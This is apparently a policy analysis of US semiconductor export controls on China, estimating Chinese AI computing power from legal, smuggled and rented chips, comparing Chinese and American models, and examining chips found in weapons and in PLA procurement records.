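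China's chip export figures should be read with similar caution. According to Ma, exports grew by 111% in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion. This total includes chips from foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants, and memory has become much more expensive. SMIC's sales to foreign customers are about $290 million a quarter, or around $1 billion over ten months, which is 0.3% of the country's chip exports.

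### China without the controls

Defenders of the controls reply that some of the growth at SMIC and the toolmakers would have happened anyway, because Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, its ten-year plan for high-tech manufacturing, in 2015. BIS began adding Chinese technology firms to the Entity List in large numbers only in 2018 and 2019.

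The reply is right about the order of events, but the controls could still speed up an existing policy. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to the most strictly controlled firms rose after those firms were listed. The controls also gave private companies a reason to accept worse or less familiar Chinese products, which subsidies alone had often failed to do. A factory manager who could buy the best American etching machine had little reason to try a Chinese one.

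The econometric studies can't measure the size of this effect for the whole country. They compare listed firms with unlisted ones, but since October 2022 the controls have applied to every advanced chip factory in China, so no unaffected Chinese factory is left for comparison. Unlisted firms may also benefit when listed firms look for new suppliers, and Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms did form new relationships with domestic suppliers. If unlisted firms gain business this way, comparing the two groups will exaggerate the damage to China.

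For advanced nodes, the history of the technology is a better guide than company accounts. If SMIC had had EUV machines and moved at TSMC's pace, it might have gone from 7nm in mid-2022 to 5nm around 2024. In late 2025 it was only about halfway from 7nm to 5nm. This is a rough estimate because SMIC might have been slower than TSMC even with the same machines. But whatever their effect on older chips, the extra research and the growth of Chinese toolmakers have not yet made up for the missing EUV machines at advanced nodes.

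## How much computing power Chinese AI developers have had

Without EUV, Chinese factories are stuck between 7nm and 5nm, but Chinese AI developers have also bought Nvidia chips legally, bought smuggled ones and rented chips in data centres abroad. A node threshold for Chinese factories does not prevent any of this. Recent estimates put Chinese developers' share of the world's AI computing power at 5% to 14%, depending on whether smuggled and rented chips are counted.

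### Estimates of the total

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that all the chips that Chinese companies could use added up to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate was about 14% of what the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
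| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the computing power China's models need for training and for serving users, and got nearly the same figure. ChinaTalk still considers the figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

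Chinese-designed chips provide less than a third of this total, and Chinese factories did not make all of them. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and TSMC may have made most of their dies. If so, SMIC's factories produced around a tenth of the computing power that Chinese developers had. The 7nm limit mattered mainly because it left developers dependent on foreign chips.

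The lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, just over 5% at the end of 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records instead. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most cross a border on their way to a data centre. It reports that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

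何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, a Taiwanese report on the same data, adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. By number, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips. The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

IFP's October 2026 estimate is much higher than ChinaTalk's count. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026) reports IFP's calculation that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, and will have 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. Some of the increase since ChinaTalk's count is real, because Huawei alone was on course to add 0.8 to 0.9 million during 2026. The rest could come from more smuggling or from different assumptions.

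China's own statistics are hard to compare with these estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that gives 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

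The number of chips at a single site also matters, because a large training run needs them together. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of the largest in China, but it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

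### Chips sold legally

As BIS tightened its limits, Nvidia designed new chips to stay just within them. ChinaTalk's estimates of Nvidia's legal sales to China are the most reliable part of the computing power count, because they rest largely on company filings.

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
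| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The A800 and H800 had slower connections to other chips but nearly the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. The H800 contains the same 5nm-class silicon as the H100, so for about a year Chinese developers could legally buy a better chip than SMIC can make even now. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report.

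The H20 has little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That works out at about $12,000 per chip, or $80,000 per H100-equivalent. Buyers are unlikely to have paid that much for the chip's arithmetic speed. The H20 is good at running trained models, and H100-equivalents understate its value for that work.

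Since 2025, Beijing has restricted legal imports as well. Washington lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS made licences possible for the faster H200. In June, eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026) reported that shipments were still stalled and that Beijing was steering large technology companies away from Nvidia. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with that report unless many were weaker products that need no licence.

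Decisions about which chips to sell to China can affect its computing power more than a generation of manufacturing technology does. In late 2025, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all AI chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. Those sales would change the ratio roughly eightfold, while moving from 7nm to 5nm makes a chip 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast.

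### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It started with the roughly 280,000 described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, guessing that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. It also made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, and combined the two to get the final figure.

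Two cases make up about 90% of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, although in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites.

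SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if the chips were in GB200 racks, which draw 145 kW each, or about 1.2 million if they were in H100 servers, which draw about 1.3 kW per chip.

The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is trade data. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes next, so the gap shows that servers travel through third countries, which isn't illegal in itself. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. They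 put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

At the prices in the Supermicro case, $11 billion buys about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, which is compatible with 1.5 gigawatts. This is a rough check, but the SemiAnalysis figure no longer looks extreme once another year of smuggling is included.

Megaspeed is also part of a political scandal. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials believed to be a spy, and identifies her as Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed had frustrated him.

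Huang resigned in November, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still set to testify before Congress next week* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November at President Trump's behest, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a public hearing for 3 December. None of these reports establishes that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China or that Huang helped anyone evade the controls.

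### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, gives a wide range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents because cloud companies do not publish the amount. IFP estimates 1 million in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

In one of the better-documented projects, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 90,000 H100s. Export rules generally allowed such arrangements because the chips never entered China.

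The delay in communicating with distant data centres seems unlikely to prevent developers from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. During training, the chips exchange their results inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to send data and instructions. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one of ChinaTalk's readers argued.

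BIS restricted renting on 19 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. As Morrison Foerster explains, a seller now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

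12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold is 760 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which fill three racks. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is more than 100 times over the threshold. But 760 H100s are still useful for training models. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million hours of H800 time, which 760 chips of the same speed could complete in about five months.

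Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster across connected sites, because BIS adds up "linked data centers" that share work and data. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would help it serve users but not train one large model. Operators whose data centres already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers.

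The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned users. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia has told the companies that build its AI servers to stop deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. If that continues, Chinese developers could lose much of their largest source of computing power, even if what SMIC can make does not change.

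### What developers say and which chips they use

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In its technical report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. David Feith of the Hudson Institute reports that leaders at Tencent have also described limited access to computing power.

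Chinese developers' choice of chips also suggests that the shortage is real, although companies that trail their rivals have an obvious reason to blame their equipment. Developers have kept using Nvidia hardware despite years of official encouragement to switch. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found that only two of the models it counted as developed exclusively in China had used Chinese chips for training. Epoch AI likewise found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia. One reason is the difficulty of training on Chinese chips, as when DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend chips and failed.

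Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes domestic chips as increasingly powering Chinese models. The Chinese developer Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei says more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 systems are in operation, and it has brought forward the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, by three quarters to early 2027.

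ByteDance is reportedly developing its own chips for running models and has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026). Running models is an easier place to start than training them, because a developer can divide the work among many small groups of chips, and a fault in one group does not stop the others.

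### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates from 2026 are similar. IFP estimates 6.5 months, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates six to nine.

A US government evaluation in May put DeepSeek about eight months behind American models. In an online discussion of the result, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter objected that American models did best on tests that only the US government can run. The commenter also offered a more innocent explanation, that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests.

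Stanford University's AI Index seems to show a much smaller gap. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the finding in terms of Arena scores, which are based on users choosing the better of two anonymous answers. The older figures appear to come from ordinary tests, so they are not comparable with the 2.7%.

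Arena scores also make differences look small. If the leading model scores about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that a user prefers the leader is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

Users may only slightly prefer American models to Chinese ones in everyday conversation even if the gap on difficult work is larger. American models seem to have lost much of their lead with ordinary users, but the gap in 2026, measured in months, was close to the average since 2023.

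The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the number of months by which Chinese models lag American ones depends on how it is measured. Suppose one American model scores 140 in January, another scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in December. The Chinese model is 11 months behind the January model, which it has beaten, and five months behind the July model, which it has not reached. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of eight months.

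### Why the gap is weak evidence about nodes

IFP puts the American advantage in computing power for training at about 16 to one. If the computing power used by leading developers quadruples each year, a 16-fold gap equals two years of growth. The measured gap in model capability is about seven months, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of their disadvantage in other ways.

Better training methods help explain the small gap between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's V4-Flash update of July 2026 kept the size and design of the April version and changed only the later stages of training. DeepSeek says the update substantially outperforms the preview of its V4-Pro model on several programming and agent tests. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, also helps because it avoids some of the work of discovering the same abilities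 independently. IFP considers distillation a key reason for the small gap. China rejects American accusations that its developers use it maliciously.

Chinese developers would probably have less computing power than American ones even without export controls, because less money is invested in AI in China. According to the AI Index, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Brookings reports that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

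Tests of the best model also leave out much of what computing power is used for. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it allows more experiments at once and more AI workers across the economy. A country could match the best model but lack the computing power to serve nearly as many users.

The node itself probably accounts for little of the gap so far. If every Chinese-designed chip in ChinaTalk's count had been 1.9 times as fast, the most that one generation is likely to give, China's total would have been 29% higher, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. At fourfold growth a year, an increase of that size takes about two months, and different ways of measuring the gap differ by more than that. The calculation leaves out the additional chips that SMIC could have made with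 EUV and better yields. Those chips will matter more if American rules cut off more of the foreign supply.

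## Chips found in weapons and in military purchase records

The military case for the controls goes beyond AI. In its August 2022 announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned satellites and noted that military and aerospace companies already use chip design software for complex circuits. At the same time, it restricted gallium oxide and diamond because devices made from them withstand higher voltages and temperatures. A year earlier, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had called supercomputing vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" (quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021).

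Missiles and drones are the easiest place to test this case, because investigators can collect the wreckage and identify the parts.

### Parts from weapons recovered in Ukraine

*Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 report by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues for the British defence think tank RUSI, examined 27 Russian military systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, 317 of them apparently from American companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

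Most of these parts were ordinary, and only about 80 of the 450 were under export controls, according to the Chartered Institute of Export and International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine*. Some were very old. A photograph in the BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip dated 1988 on a circuit board from a 9M727 cruise missile. The best factories at the time worked at around 1,000nm.

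The Kh-101, a newer cruise missile, has similarly simple parts. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Missile Kh-101 № 3152631318006* lists a Texas Instruments chip from the computer that corrects the missile's flight, and the chip's part number is for a model that stores only eight bits.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, has a larger collection of more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, described in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025). In the most extreme case, a North Korean ballistic missile, CAR identified more than 290 components, all of them foreign. It has found no evidence that North Korea makes its own chips for weapons. North Korea has no advanced chip industry and has been under heavy UN sanctions since 2006, but it can evidently still build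 a guided ballistic missile from parts it buys through distributors.

Russia has replaced some foreign parts with its own. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from 2024, Russian companies made 29% of the components dated 2021 and 94% of those dated 2024. Russian factories work at around 90nm and older, which suggests that a missile can do without advanced chips. The evidence is limited because it comes from one missile, and a count of parts gives a voltage regulator the same weight as the main processor. The missile had 71 voltage converters among its almost 800 intact components.

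There are two other reasons for caution. Investigators usually record a component's manufacturer and date but not its node, which often has to be inferred from the part number or age. The weapons are also not Chinese, and nobody has published a comparable collection of Chinese ones. China has far better factories than Russia and may use newer chips where they help.

Even so, a node threshold would miss most of what CAR found. Western governments instead listed the types of products that Russia needs, and Hayes reports that this list covers more than 90% of the components in a sample from three weapon systems.

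### Why weapons use old nodes

Hayes dates the 9M727's entry into service to 2006 and the Kh-101's to 2012, years before TSMC began mass-producing 7nm chips in 2018. Engineers could put newer chips into later production runs, but they would have to redesign the boards, adapt the software and repeat the tests for shock, vibration and temperature. It is often easier to keep buying the old part, or to stockpile it before the manufacturer stops making it.

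Old nodes also suit small production runs, because fewer units share the design cost. If a 5nm chip costs $40 million to design, the figure Hong Shibin gave in 2022, the design adds $8,000 to each of 5,000 missiles but only 80 cents to each of 50 million phones. Armies can use fairly recent nodes without paying for a custom design by buying field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), mass-produced chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. The Insider explains that FPGAs suit products that need performance more than volume, and that Russia's arms industry buys them abroad because it can't make them.

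Heat is another problem. Military-grade parts typically must work from −55°C to 125°C, compared with 0°C to 70°C for ordinary commercial ones. Transistors leak more current as they get hotter, and a dense chip concentrates the resulting heat in a small area.

Radiation is more complicated. A memory cell holds a bit as a small electric charge:

Q = C × V

Here C is the cell's capacitance and V is its voltage. With illustrative values, an old cell of 2 femtofarads at 1.8 volts holds 3.6 femtocoulombs, while a modern cell of 0.2 femtofarads at 0.75 volts holds 0.15, so a cosmic ray can flip the modern cell by depositing 1/24 as much charge. But the modern cell is also a smaller target, and its thin fin collects less of the charge a particle leaves in the silicon underneath. Gate-all-around transistors should continue this trend, which is probably why BIS called them more radiation-tolerant.

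Space hardware uses both old and new nodes. The RAD750, the main processor of NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, comes from the 250nm and 150nm generations and runs at no more than 200 MHz. But AMD sells a 7nm FPGA for satellites that process radio signals or images in orbit. Satellites have little power to spare, so the case for efficient chips is stronger for them than for a missile that flies for an hour.

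Most of the chips in any electronic system do jobs other than advanced computing. Kleinhans and Lee (2022) note in *China Semiconductor Observatory Baseline Report 2022* that analog chips, power chips and microcontrollers depend on nodes with larger features, and that many industries rely mainly on 28nm and above. They were describing industry in general, but missiles use many of the same parts.

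### Radar and gallium nitride

A radar has to transmit a strong radio signal, which the transistors in an advanced logic chip can't produce because they work at less than one volt. Gallium nitride can withstand roughly ten times the electric field that silicon can, so amplifiers made from it can run at 28 to 50 volts. Their gates are often 150 to 250nm long. Shorter gates help at very high frequencies, but the material matters more than the manufacturing node.

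The gain in range is smaller than one might expect. In a modern radar with N small transmitters, each with power p, the range R follows

R⁴ ∝ p × N³

The number of transmitters is cubed because adding transmitters increases the total power, narrows the beam and enlarges the antenna that receives the echo. Five times the power per transmitter increases the radar's range by a factor of 5^(1/4) ≈ 1.5.

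China is in a strong position on gallium. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists it among the materials whose export Beijing restricts in response to American controls. BIS's 2022 controls on gallium oxide and diamond address high-power electronics and are unrelated to the 5nm and 7nm limits.

The radar also has to process the echoes, and this is a job for logic chips. Suppose it has 1,000 receivers, each taking 100 million samples per second, and combines them into ten beams at eight operations per sample:

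1,000 × 10⁸ × 10 × 8 = 8 × 10¹² operations per second

Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip, performs 19.5 × 10¹² operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so in theory one could do this part of the radar's work. A fighter aircraft would benefit from a more efficient chip, but 7nm is enough for a capable radar.

### Phytium and the supercomputers that followed

Designing a weapon can take much more computing power than flying it. *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021), a Washington Post investigation republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), described a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC). A People's Liberation Army (PLA) major general runs the centre, which has been on the Entity List since 1999. Former American officials and Western analysts said the machine simulated heat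 and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

Its processors came from Phytium, a Chinese design company with links to the military. CARDC's scientists named Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips in papers from 2018 and 2019, though the papers did not discuss hypersonic weapons. Phytium bought design software from Cadence and Synopsys. The Taiwanese company Alchip handled the last stage of design, and TSMC manufactured the chips. Phytium had signed an agreement with Alchip stating that the chips were not for military use.

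Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado, told the newspaper that designers have to analyse hundreds to thousands of configurations, and that without supercomputers the work could take a decade. If each configuration took one day on a one-petaflop machine (10¹⁵ operations per second), 1,000 of them would take almost three years. An exaflop machine, which is a thousand times faster, could in principle finish them in a day.

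On 8 April 2021, BIS put Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, citing their support for China's military and its weapons of mass destruction programmes (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). The listing did not by itself stop TSMC from supplying Phytium, according to Caixin Global's *US Adds 7 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Export Ban List* (2021). But TSMC reportedly suspended Phytium's orders, and the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that Phytium would have to rely on a stockpile of 7nm chips.

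The cut-off hurt Phytium, but it did not keep China out of exascale computing. State media had said that Tianhe-3, the next big military-linked supercomputer, would use Phytium's 2000 series, which is made on TSMC's 16nm process, according to Asia Times. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) instead describes the finished Tianhe-3 as using the MT-3000, a chip from China's National University of Defense Technology. The Tom's Hardware article *China's secretive Tianhe-3 supercomputer uses homegrown hybrid CPU* names SMIC as the likely manufacturer. American software may have contributed to the university's chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 to charges over selling design tools to the university between 2015 and 2021, even though BIS had put the university on its Entity List in 2015.

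LineShine, the newest machine, took first place in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It belongs to the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, one of the seven organisations that BIS listed alongside Phytium. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes simulations of wall turbulence and of the airflow around a complete aircraft. The physics is closely related to that of a hypersonic vehicle, though the report does not mention weapons work.

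| | Sunway TaihuLight | Tianhe-3 | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | SW26010 | MT-3000 | LX2 |
| Node | 28nm | Estimated 14nm to 7nm | Unconfirmed, probably 7nm class |
| Theoretical peak, 64-bit | 0.125 exaflops | 1.6 exaflops | 2.7 exaflops |
| Peak per processor | 3 teraflops | 11.5 teraflops | 60 teraflops |

Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* infers that LineShine uses SMIC's 7nm-class process because TSMC and EUV machines are unavailable, but nobody has published a teardown to confirm it.

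A chip's manufacturing node affects the electricity bill. On Dongarra's figures for the standard benchmark, TaihuLight performs 6 billion operations per second per watt and LineShine 52 billion. An exaflop would take about 164 MW at TaihuLight's efficiency and 19 MW at LineShine's. Not all of that difference comes from the node, but exascale computing would be expensive for a country limited to 28nm chips.

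The step beyond 7nm looks much less important. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine overtook, uses compute dies made on TSMC's 5nm process and performs 50 billion operations per second per watt by Dongarra's figures, or about 61 billion if calculated from a lower power draw that TOP500 has listed. Either LineShine's design makes up for most of the difference between the manufacturing processes, or its chips are made on a better process than outsiders assume.

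SMIC could also supply the chips for a machine like LineShine without much difficulty. LineShine has 22,680 nodes (networked computers), each with two processors, and each processor has two compute dies, for a total of about 91,000. If the dies are as large as those in Huawei's Ascend 910C and each wafer yields only 11 working dies, SMIC would need about 8,200 wafers. That is less than two weeks of production at the low estimate of its advanced capacity, 20,000 wafers a month.

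LineShine is far less impressive as an AI machine. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 11 exaflops, equal to about 11,000 H100s, or 0.4% of what ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) said the result may be better evidence of self-sufficiency than of China's place in the AI race.

### Drones that recognise targets

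Drones are the clearest example of recent chips in weapons. Russia's Lancet-3 uses an Nvidia Jetson module to find and follow objects, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*. In 2025 a Ukrainian general reported the newer Jetson Orin in a version of the Shahed attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026) reports another Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, though Ukrainian intelligence said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI.

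A Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and cameras. Samsung makes its chip on an 8nm process, which SMIC can roughly match. The version in the S-71 is advertised at about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is at most 800. That is half the lowest TPP that can put a data-centre chip in BIS's strictest category.

The Jetson that Ukraine says it found in a Russian S-71M missile came out a year after Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in 2022. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* quotes Nvidia as saying that second-hand Jetsons are available "through many reseller channels". If Russia can get them, China can too, and China also has its own phone processors that it could use instead.

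### What the Chinese military tries to buy

The PLA publishes records of many of its purchases, including AI chips. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 66,000 of these records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all were American designs from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and they included FPGAs as well as graphics processors. None of the seven suppliers was on an American control list, and probably none of the chips needed a licence at the time. CSET also looked for contracts for Chinese-designed AI chips and reported finding none.

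BIS restricted the A100 and H100 that October, but the Chinese military's requests for chips continued. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), an analysis for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* cites a count of about 500 attempts to obtain A100, A800, H100 or H800 chips between 2019 and 2025. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access.

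McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives three examples of purchase requests. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with help from DeepSeek and Alibaba language models. A July 2025 request was for a server with H20s to run simulations. A 2024 request sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply V100s or A100s.

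Chinese universities and research institutions also bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Buyers often hid the chips in large orders with many other products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners have won bids since 2022 to supply institutions that the US government has listed for military ties, though not every deal is known to have included Nvidia chips.

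| Study | Records | Period | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 66,000 | 2020 | 97 AI chips in 24 contracts |
| Costello | More than 3,800 | 2019–2025 | About 500 attempts to get restricted Nvidia chips |
| C4ADS | Not stated | July 2025 – January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips |

These counts can't be compared directly, because a request may not lead to a delivery and can cover many chips. They also leave out secret purchases, which may well be the largest. A rise in the counts could mean that the PLA wants more AI chips, that more suppliers refuse to sell them, or just that researchers are searching harder.

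A comparable count for Huawei's Ascend chips is harder to find. McFaul and Bresnick report that many PLA documents now require domestic technology, which should favour Huawei. But Costello found American accelerators inside servers that the records described as domestic, so this requirement doesn't prove that the buyer got a Chinese chip.

### Whether an army needs few chips or many

The main objection to the military case rests on these small numbers. An army that needs only dozens or hundreds of chips can get them whatever the threshold is. Even 97 top-end GPUs would fit into about a dozen standard servers. *Silicon Twist* itself compares a crackdown on suppliers to "whack-a-mole", and Defense One (2022) quotes its authors' warning that chips in transit have no easily observable signature.

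Nvidia's Jensen Huang objects that the PLA doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. The procurement records contradict the idea that the PLA avoids Nvidia, but McFaul and Bresnick concede they can't tell how much it uses the chips.

Defenders of the controls reply that useful military AI takes far more computing power than these orders provide. This depends on whether the army trains its own models or only runs existing ones. The DeepSeek-70B model in the laboratory's request has 70 billion parameters, which occupy 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it just fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s. The 16 chips could run eight copies. Training DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.79 million H800 GPU-hours, would take the same 16 chips 20 years.

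The PLA can avoid training its own models by using civilian ones. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted a cyber training system that could connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, sensing and targeting.

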